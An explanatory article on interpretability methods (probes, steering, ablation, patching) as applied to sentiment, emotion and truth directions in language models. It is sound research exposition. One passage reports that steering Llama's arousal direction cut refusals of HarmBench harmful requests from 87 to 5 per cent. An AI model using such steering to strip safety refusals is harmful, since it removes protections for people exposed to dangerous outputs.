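# Linear probes and causal interventions on sentiment, truthfulness and refusal directions in language models

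## Directions, linear probes and interventions

Linear probes and causal interventions are two methods for studying what a language model represents internally. As a language model processes text, it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers that make up its internal state. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a film review is positive. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes the numbers while the model runs to see whether the output changes. In many of the experiments, both methods use a single direction, which is a line through the space of possible internal states. The states sort along this line by sentiment, by the truth of a statement, or by whether the model is about to refuse a request. Both methods require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers run them on open-weight models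 rather than the leading laboratories' closed models.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, that is, an ordered list of numbers. Every such vector in a given model has the same length: 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in the Qwen model and 80 in the Llama. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. In a simplified form of the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated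 by a Single Direction*, with x for the vector of one token at the start of a layer, this is

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to make it common to describe models in terms of this stream. Because the layers only add to it, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

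An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer, so researchers have to choose which token and layer to examine. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole prompt. Experiments on what a model is about to do therefore often use that activation, taken before the model has produced any of its answer.

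### The linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. The position of an activation x along a direction u is their dot product, written u·x, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent properties as directions, so that one dot product would indicate how positive a text is, or whether it is in French.

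The idea predates today's models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a small neural network to predict words on 320 million words of broadcast news, then examined the vector it had learned for each word. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, apple − apples was close to car − cars. This makes it possible to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to", one computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector is closest in direction, which is queen. Although the network had not been trained on analogies, the best vectors, 1,600 numbers long and pooled from several networks, gave the right word for 39.6 per cent of 8,000 grammatical analogies (such as "good is to better as rough is to what?"). Guessing succeeds in a small fraction of one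 per cent of cases.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about how far the regularity extends. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test but below 30 per cent on a larger one. They attribute the term's current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Nelson Elhage and colleagues, 2022), and count 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

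Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong and a weak reading of the hypothesis. The strong reading, that every property a network uses has its own direction, is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle and several models represent numbers on a spiral. The weak reading, that some properties have directions, is hard to test, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a property that doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the layer, the property and the data. To show why the exact property matters, they cite a small model that other researchers had trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the position linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour. Linear probes for whether a square held a stone of the player to move or of the opponent reached 99 per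 cent accuracy, while probes for whether it held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent.

It is less clear why directions arise at all. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of text where hidden concepts generate the words, learning next-token probabilities produces linear structure as a by-product, whatever the architecture. But Lee and colleagues point out that theoretical results of this kind cover only the final layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, which the theory does not yet explain.

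"Linear representation" has also meant different things to different researchers. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three senses in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the first, pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen, differ by parallel vectors. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. A vector that fits one sense may not fit the others, and most of the experimental work consists of checking whether it does.

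### Fitting a probe

A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in the activation), and b is a constant. Positive scores count as one class and negative scores as the other.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and a fitting procedure adjusts w and b until these probabilities agree as well as possible with the labels of a set of training examples. Dividing w by its own length gives the direction.

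Difference in means involves no fitting procedure. One averages the activations of all examples that have the property, averages those of all examples that lack it, and subtracts:

r = (mean activation of the positive class) − (mean activation of the negative class)

Subtracting one average activation from the other gives a vector with a direction and a length, which is the distance between the two averages. Logistic regression can give a different direction on the same data because it also accounts for how the activations scatter around their averages.

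Either method will pick up anything that distinguishes the two classes. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a training set happen to be mostly about men, a probe for French may also learn something about men. The usual remedy is to use contrast pairs, two inputs that differ as nearly as possible only in the property under study. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built such pairs to study when a model declines to answer. For example, "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" has one answer, but removing "2006" makes the question ambiguous. They computed a difference in means from 64 pairs for each of three reasons to abstain (an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional, a harmful request) and compared these directions with ones from question sets of unrelated origin. In Qwen3-4B, the directions from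 matched pairs had the larger effect on abstention for all three reasons. The comparison somewhat favors the matched pairs because the test questions came from the same templates, but with unrelated question sets, differences of topic and style do also end up in the direction.

### Scoring a probe and comparing directions

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even when the labels are meaningless, so only its performance on unseen examples is informative. An out-of-distribution test is harder still, because the new examples differ in kind from the training examples, for instance in subject or sentence form.

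Many papers report the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a truth probe gives two true statements the scores 3 and 1 and two false statements the scores 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly inverted ranking gives 0, in which case the information is present but the sign is wrong. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold, so a probe can rank new examples almost perfectly and still misclassify many of them if all the scores have shifted up or down.

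Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of d dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of around 1/√d in size, or about 0.02 for the 2,560-dimensional activations of Qwen3-4B. Even a cosine of 0.3 between two directions is therefore far larger than chance would give. A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, because almost any two unrelated vectors would have one.

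### Interventions

Activation addition adds a multiple a of a vector r, the steering vector, to the activation:

x′ = x + a·r

Positive a pushes towards the property and negative a away from it. Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction. With u for r divided by its length,

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Activation patching needs two runs. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, stores an activation y, and inserts it in place of x while the model processes a matched prompt, for instance "This movie was terrible" in place of "This movie was great". If the answer switches, that activation carried the difference. Directional patching replaces only the part along one direction:

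x′ = x + (u·y − u·x)u

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations work. Let r = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Take the activation x = (5, 0). Its position along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so its projection onto u is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Ablation subtracts this projection and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose position along u is zero. Addition with a = 1 gives (8, 4). For patching, let the stored activation be y = (0, 5), whose position along u is 4.

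| Operation | Result | Position along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Directional ablation | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Activation addition, a = 1 | (8, 4) | 8 |
| Directional patching from y | (5.6, 0.8) | 4 |
| Full activation patching from y | (0, 5) | 4 |

Ablation, addition and directional patching all leave the perpendicular part of x, (3.2, −2.4), unchanged. Full patching changes this part too, so we cannot tell from full patching alone which direction mattered.

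Addition was also the more severe intervention in the example, lengthening the activation from 5 to about 8.9, while ablation shortened it to 4. A larger multiple would lengthen it further, beyond what ordinary text would produce. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that large multipliers degraded the quality of the text, so they limited the range they used. Itai and colleagues likewise saw output collapse, for example into repetition, when they intervened in the early layers. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer but ablate at every layer, in both cases at every token. If they ablated at only one layer, later layers could write the same component back.

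Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that these procedures treat several mathematically distinct things as one. The length of r affects addition but not ablation. Probe weights also differ in kind from steering vectors, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the probe weights and the steering vector are both (3, 4), and someone rewrites the model so that the first number of every activation is doubled. The steering vector that makes the same change is now (6, 4), while the probe that gives the same scores has weights (1.5, 4). Their cosine similarity has dropped from 1 to about 0.81, even though the model may behave exactly as before. Park and colleagues show that, for a rescaling just before the output step, adjusting the output weights can keep every prediction the same. Cosines between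 directions are useful in practice, but they depend on a choice of geometry that training does not determine.

### What each test can show, and its control

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) applied a probe, addition and ablation to one behaviour of one model, which makes it easy to see what each contributes. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as one to draft a message with an unkind premise.

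A logistic regression probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the two would happen. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, peaked at 0.87 on unseen examples, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. For example, in Jalal-Kamali's own check, a probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, still reached 0.72, even though that model had produced none of these responses. Some of the requests were more ambiguous than others, and any competent model would represent that.

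To test addition, Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-in-means direction from half of the requests and added multiples of it at layer 40 while the model answered the other 50. The rate of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0 per cent at the strongest negative setting to 40 per cent without intervention and 86 per cent at the strongest positive setting. This shows that adding the direction is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without intervention, since many different vectors can have the same effect.

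Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a direction. Removing the direction at all 80 layers reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9. With the two halves of the data swapped, they fell from 23 of 50 to 5, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. So the behaviour depended on the direction in most cases. These are small samples of a single behaviour, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

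These results need a control, because any intervention disturbs the model's computation and might change its behaviour whatever the direction. The standard control repeats the experiment with a random direction. Jalal-Kamali's random ablation altered the wording of 42 of 50 responses, but the number of clarifying questions fell only from 21 to 19, and in the other half it stayed at 23. Patching needs the same control. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), patching along a random direction scored between 0.0 and 0.6 per cent on measures where 100 per cent would be a complete reversal of the output.

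A random-direction control matters most when a vector is added to the activations, because that vector can be very large. Jalal-Kamali's strongest setting was 12, about the length of a typical activation at that layer (12.1). That sweep compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, and Jalal-Kamali used a random direction only in the ablation experiment. Itai and colleagues added random vectors in their abstention experiments and found that they had no effect.

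A random direction gives a baseline for probes by showing how well an arbitrary weighted sum separates the classes. This baseline is low because fitting a probe adjusts thousands of weights to the data, while a random direction isn't fitted at all. A fairer comparison is a probe fitted in the same way to shuffled labels. Jalal-Kamali repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels at each layer he tested, and from layer 16 onward the real labels gave better results than every shuffled run.

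A random direction may be too weak a control even for interventions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports the effects of adding vectors for simple word tasks to a model's activations, compared with the effects of other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and none of four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, which would have looked like a success without further comparisons. But three structured comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The random control showed that the vector's length did not fully explain the effect, but showing that the effect was specific to the intended task requires comparison with other meaningful directions.

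## The sentiment direction

The best-known early sentiment direction was a single number in a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads text step by step and keeps a running summary. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained such a network to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. The network's summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to these units, inspected its weights and found one unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

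The researchers also intervened on the sentiment unit. When they held it at +1, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!". When they held it at −1, the network generated mostly complaints, although one began "Great little item".

A unit is a direction with only one nonzero entry. There is no particular reason for sentiment to have its own entry in a transformer, since each layer can read and write any weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions that were spread over many entries. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models only continue text and were not trained as chat assistants.

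### Toy film reviews and four simple methods

Tigges and colleagues began with reviews made from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated). The researchers subtracted the average logit of five negative next words, such as "terrible", from the average logit of five positive ones, such as "great". This logit difference is positive when the model favours a positive conclusion.

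They used the activations at 55 adjectives to find a direction and kept another 30 adjectives for testing. They used the verbs only for testing. Difference in means and logistic regression work as described in the previous section, and both need the labels. K-means ignores the labels and splits the activations into two clusters so that each activation lies as close as possible to the average of its cluster. The direction runs from one average to the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most. K-means and PCA can recover sentiment only if it is one of the largest differences between the activations. This condition is fairly easy to meet here because the template keeps everything but the two words fixed.

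### Distributed alignment search

The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), chooses the direction by how intervening on it changes the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, where they explain the idea with a network small enough to work through by hand.

The network computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). It then adds the two hidden numbers and subtracts 1.8, and a positive result means yes. For (0, 1) the result is −1.2, and for (1, 1) it is 0.08, so both answers are correct.

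The network keeps the first input along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34), so patching a single hidden number can miss it. Copying the first hidden number from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still a no. From this result, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not keep the first input separately. Directional patching instead copies the position along u, which is 0 for (−0.34, 0.94), the hidden state on (0, 1), and 1 for (0.60, 1.28), the hidden state on (1, 1). The patch therefore adds u once, which gives (0.60, 1.28) and changes the answer to yes.

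In a real model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. Tigges and colleagues used the simplest version, which learns a single direction u. They start with some u, patch along it between a positive and a negative review, and measure the logit difference. They then calculate how a small change to each entry of u would affect this difference, adjust u so that the patch reverses the model's sentiment prediction more strongly, and repeat. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. DAS has an advantage in any later test of causal effect because it uses the model's output as well as its activations, while the other four methods use only the activations.

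Such a search can get a perfect score and still misidentify what the model has stored. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. DAS found a part of the activation that behaved, in every swap, as though it held the relation between the two words, for example that "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words, from which the relation can be worked out.

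### How far the five directions agree

In the first layer of GPT2-small, logistic regression and difference in means gave nearly the same sentiment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.991. The lowest similarity was between the DAS and K-means directions, at 0.726. None of the five directions had a cosine similarity above 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret the five as noisy approximations of a single direction.

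The cosines are far above chance, so the directions found with different methods clearly have something in common. But a cosine of 0.726 is an angle of about 43 degrees, and only about half of one direction's squared length (0.726² ≈ 0.53) lies along the other. Two such directions can rank words similarly but have rather different effects when used for interventions.

To test what the directions track outside the template, Tigges and colleagues ran GPT2-small on ordinary web text and collected the tokens in the top and bottom 0.1 per cent along each direction. GPT-4 then labelled each token in context as positive, negative or neutral. Its labels matched the token's side of the direction for 78 per cent of tokens with K-means and 89 per cent with logistic regression, with the other methods in between. Tokens in the middle of the range were mostly neutral. GPT-4's labels received only a cursory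 human check, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

In later layers, what the sentiment direction tracks depends on the sentence as well as the word. Negation can test whether a direction tracks more than the connotation of single words, because "fail" is a negative word but "You never fail" is praise. In 27 negated examples, the negated word moved from the negative to the positive side, or the reverse, between layers 1 and 10 in 96 per cent of cases along the DAS direction and 78 per cent along the PCA direction.

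### Patching real reviews

The harder test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. Tigges and colleagues dropped the 17 per cent of phrases that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, then matched positive and negative phrases of equal token length to make 460 pairs. They patched along each direction at a single layer and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The test was out-of-distribution because the directions came from the toy adjectives.

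| Direction | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Toy reviews: answers flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
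| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Intervening along a direction found from 55 adjectives in one sentence template changes the model's sentiment classification of reviews written by real people, while intervening along a random direction has almost no effect. This holds even when the direction is found with PCA, which uses no labels. The figures are the best over all layers, so they somewhat overstate the effect, but the random direction's figures were selected the same way.

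Part of the gap between 53.5 and 17.4 per cent comes from counting flips instead of measuring the change in logit difference. A change of 100 per cent in the logit difference is a complete reversal, so an answer flips at around 50 per cent if the two phrases in a pair are about equally strong. DAS changes the logit difference by 47.0 per cent on average, close to that threshold, and flips roughly half of the answers. Difference in means changes it by 27.5 per cent, which is enough to flip the answer only for pairs that respond unusually strongly. DAS therefore flips about three times as many answers as difference in means, although its effect on the logit difference is only 1.7 times as large.

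The remaining difference probably arises because difference in means picks up everything that separates positive from negative adjectives, including differences that later layers ignore, while DAS keeps whatever affects the answer. DAS is therefore the better guide to what the model can use, but an optimised direction can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A later section covers this illusion. DAS can also overfit. In tests by Tigges and colleagues, it flipped 53.5 per cent of Treebank answers with one dimension, 49.0 per cent with two and 39.4 per cent with three. They found the same problem in GPT2-small, where extra dimensions improved the fit on the training template but not on a different one.

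Even the best direction left 46.5 per cent of the answers unchanged. Sentiment may depend on other directions too, but the test itself could also explain some of the unchanged answers. It patched only one layer, and emotional words rarely occupy the same positions in two natural phrases of equal length.

Activation addition gave a result consistent with the patching experiments, though it was less controlled. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT2-small an enthusiastic film review that broke off just before its last adjective, then added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the model's activations. The continuations became gradually more negative and stayed more or less coherent. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, and based most of their confidence on the patching results.

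### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues found that when a model needs an answer, it fetches sentiment only partly from the emotional words themselves. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. In GPT2-small, nine heads accounted for most of the behaviour on the toy reviews. Some copied sentiment straight from the adjective and the verb to the last token. Others copied it to the second occurrence of "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this indirect route summarisation, because a token with no sentiment of its own comes to hold the sentiment of the preceding text.

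Punctuation had the same role in Pythia-2.8b. The prompts were short stories about two people: "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the opposite for Mark, an invitation to a gala, and finally "John feels very". The model should continue with "nervous" for John and "excited" for Mark. Tigges and colleagues swapped activations between stories with opposite preferences. They kept each token's attention to earlier tokens fixed, so that the model could not draw on other tokens instead. Swapping the whole phrase, including the comma, changed the logit difference by 75 per cent. Swapping only the commas changed it by 37 per cent, about as much as swapping only the words (38 per cent).

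Patching the full stops had a larger effect, relative to patching the phrases, when more irrelevant text followed "John loves parties." The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 tokens about a red hat, 0.92 with 18 tokens and 1.15 with 22. This trend comes from one template and might not hold for much longer texts. Researchers looking for truth directions have also read activations at the punctuation that ends a statement.

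To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues returned to the Treebank and chose reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, while ablating random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent. Ablating the DAS direction only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points.

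The paper's abstract reports these results as 76 and 36 per cent, which are shares of the accuracy above chance. Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a model that scores 100 per cent is 50 points above chance. The full ablation removed 38 of those points (38/50 = 76 per cent), and the ablation at commas removed 18 (18/50 = 36 per cent). The abstract also attributes nearly half of the loss to the commas, which is the ratio of the two drops (18/38 ≈ 47 per cent).

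That last share depends on the measure. The full ablation reduced the logit difference by 71 per cent and the comma ablation by 18 per cent, so by logit difference the commas account for only a quarter of the effect. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when an answer crosses the threshold. In a separate test, Tigges and colleagues replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes everything specific to that review. Accuracy fell by 19 per cent, about the same as when they removed only the sentiment direction there. For this task, nearly all the useful information at the commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

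### One direction or two

Tigges and colleagues are unsure whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only what several more specific directions have in common, and they suspect that closer study would split it further. They also warn that small datasets, combined with many possible settings and metrics, make it easy to tune an experiment until it gives good results. DAS did best on most of their measures but was also the most likely to overfit, so they kept logistic regression and the other simple methods as a check.

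It is also unclear whether the model has one sentiment direction with positive and negative ends or two separate directions, one for positive and one for negative. Researchers who had found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether good or bad, concluded that the question has no definite answer. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. If we start with a positive direction p and a negative direction n, then y is (p − n)/2 and x is (p + n)/2. Both pairs span the same plane. Under either description, the difference in means between positive and negative text points along y, because x cancels in the subtraction.

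### One direction across tones and audiences

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked how much of the difference between positive and negative text a single direction captures. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers). Each event has a positive and a negative version in each of these eight styles, for a total of 3,536 texts. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activation on the negative text from its activation on the positive text. They then averaged these differences over 155 events to get the shared sentiment direction. They did this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024.

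On 33 new events, the average difference over the four tones and the average over the four audiences were both closely aligned with the shared direction (median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975). But when Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each individual difference, 83.3% to 90.9% of its length remained.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns averages and the second concerns single pairs. If each difference has a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the event and its wording, its total length is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. Removing the shared part leaves a length of 2, or 0.89 of the total. The shared part makes up a fifth of the squared length, which is within the range of 0.172 to 0.301 that Du and colleagues measured.

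Averaging leaves the shared part at length 1, because it points the same way in every difference. The perpendicular parts point in many directions and largely cancel, so the average of n unrelated ones has a length of about 2/√n. Each average in the test covers 132 differences, from 33 events in four styles. If all 132 perpendicular parts are unrelated, their average has a length of about 0.17, and the cosine with the shared direction rises to 0.985. If the four versions of an event all had the same perpendicular part, only 33 would be independent, and the cosine would be 0.944. The measured cosines lie between these two values.

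A good and a bad account of the same event use different words, which must affect the activation somewhat, so a large remainder is weak evidence against a single sentiment direction. However, the remainder also depends on style. Du and colleagues averaged the remainders for each tone and assigned each new remainder to the nearest average. This identified the correct tone with an accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels. For audiences, the accuracy was 5 to 33 points above that percentile.

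Du and colleagues then steered Llama from one tone to another with vectors perpendicular to the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the intended tone in 564 of 608 comparisons with unsteered text and text steered by three kinds of control vector. Of 152 steered outputs, 150 kept the sentiment that the prompt had asked for, even though the vectors were about 0.78 times as long as the activation itself. But this experiment does not show that the model uses the remainders. Du and colleagues computed the steering vectors by averaging over positive and negative versions, which gives the direction of a tone in general, not how the tone alters the contrast between positive and negative. Their evidence for that effect comes only from stored activations.

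### Valence, arousal and emotion vectors

In 2026, several groups placed the sentiment direction within a larger map of emotions. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how agitated the person is). Joy and anger differ mostly in valence, while sadness and anger differ mostly in arousal. A sentiment direction should correspond to valence.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used a large set of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions to compute a difference in means between each emotion and neutral text, then applied PCA to the 27 vectors. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, so the emotion vectors differ most along a direction that roughly separates pleasant from unpleasant. No single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Combining several components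 raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a high correlation is easy to get with only 27 points to fit. A better test compared the positions of 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because a word's arousal depends more on its context.

Steering along the valence axis moved the tone of Llama's text by 0.75 in one direction and 0.73 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also raised arousal, by 0.49 when steering towards pleasant and by 0.22 when steering towards unpleasant. Increasing arousal reduced refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87 to 5 per cent, while steering along nine random directions had little effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", have their own valence and arousal, and that steering the emotional tone makes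 these words more or less probable.

Suppose neutral text is at zero, positive text at x + y and negative text at x − y, where x and y are the two directions from the question of one or two sentiment directions. The three then form a V with neutral text at the point. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found roughly this shape in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are hard to separate count as close. They drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as well as possible. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in LLaMA.

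Choi and Weber also tested whether the bend in the V matters by comparing this map with one that measures distances along the curve. The curved version was hardly better with two or more dimensions, but with one dimension it preserved the neighbourhoods of emotions clearly better in both smaller models. A single straight direction therefore loses some structure that a plane mostly keeps. This result is weakened by the models' poor accuracy at naming the emotions. The Gemma model was right for about 19 per cent of comments and the Mistral model for about 14 per cent, and Choi and Weber built their maps from the correct cases only.

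In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest model in this line of work. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in neutral text from the resulting vectors, to reduce influences unrelated to emotion. The paper says explicitly that such vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

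The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous altered the vector readings at the colon just before the model's reply, another token with no emotional content of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors tracked the emotion relevant at each token, and they found no lasting record of how any one character feels. The model could attend to earlier tokens when needed.

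To test for causal effects, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into chess-style Elo ratings. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the probability of choosing an activity from 50% to about 77%. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its readings had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. This comparison is a stronger control than a random direction because all 35 are meaningful emotion vectors, and their effects still differ as one would expect from their readings.

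## Two early searches for truth: contrast-consistent search and inference-time intervention

Two papers made truth directions a research topic. Truth is harder to label than sentiment because nobody knows whether some statements are true, and a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a truth direction without labels. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used labels to find such directions, then added them to a model's activations to make its answers more truthful.

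"Truth" in this work can refer to the truth of an input, meaning a statement the model reads, or the correctness of an output, meaning an answer the model produces. The two can differ. For example, a model that has just read a list of popular myths may continue with another myth because that is the most likely text, even though its activations still separate myths from facts. Burns and colleagues studied inputs, while Li and colleagues found directions on inputs and used them to try to change outputs.

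### Contrast-consistent search

Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's activation at the last token of each text. One of the two texts is true, but the method does not use information about which one.

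The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, using the formula for logistic regression. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

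L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is small when at least one probability is close to 0. Without the confidence term, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
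|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probability that the answer is yes is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the top row and 0.15 in the second. These opposite answers have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction represents "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one, so their evaluation used labels to choose the sign.

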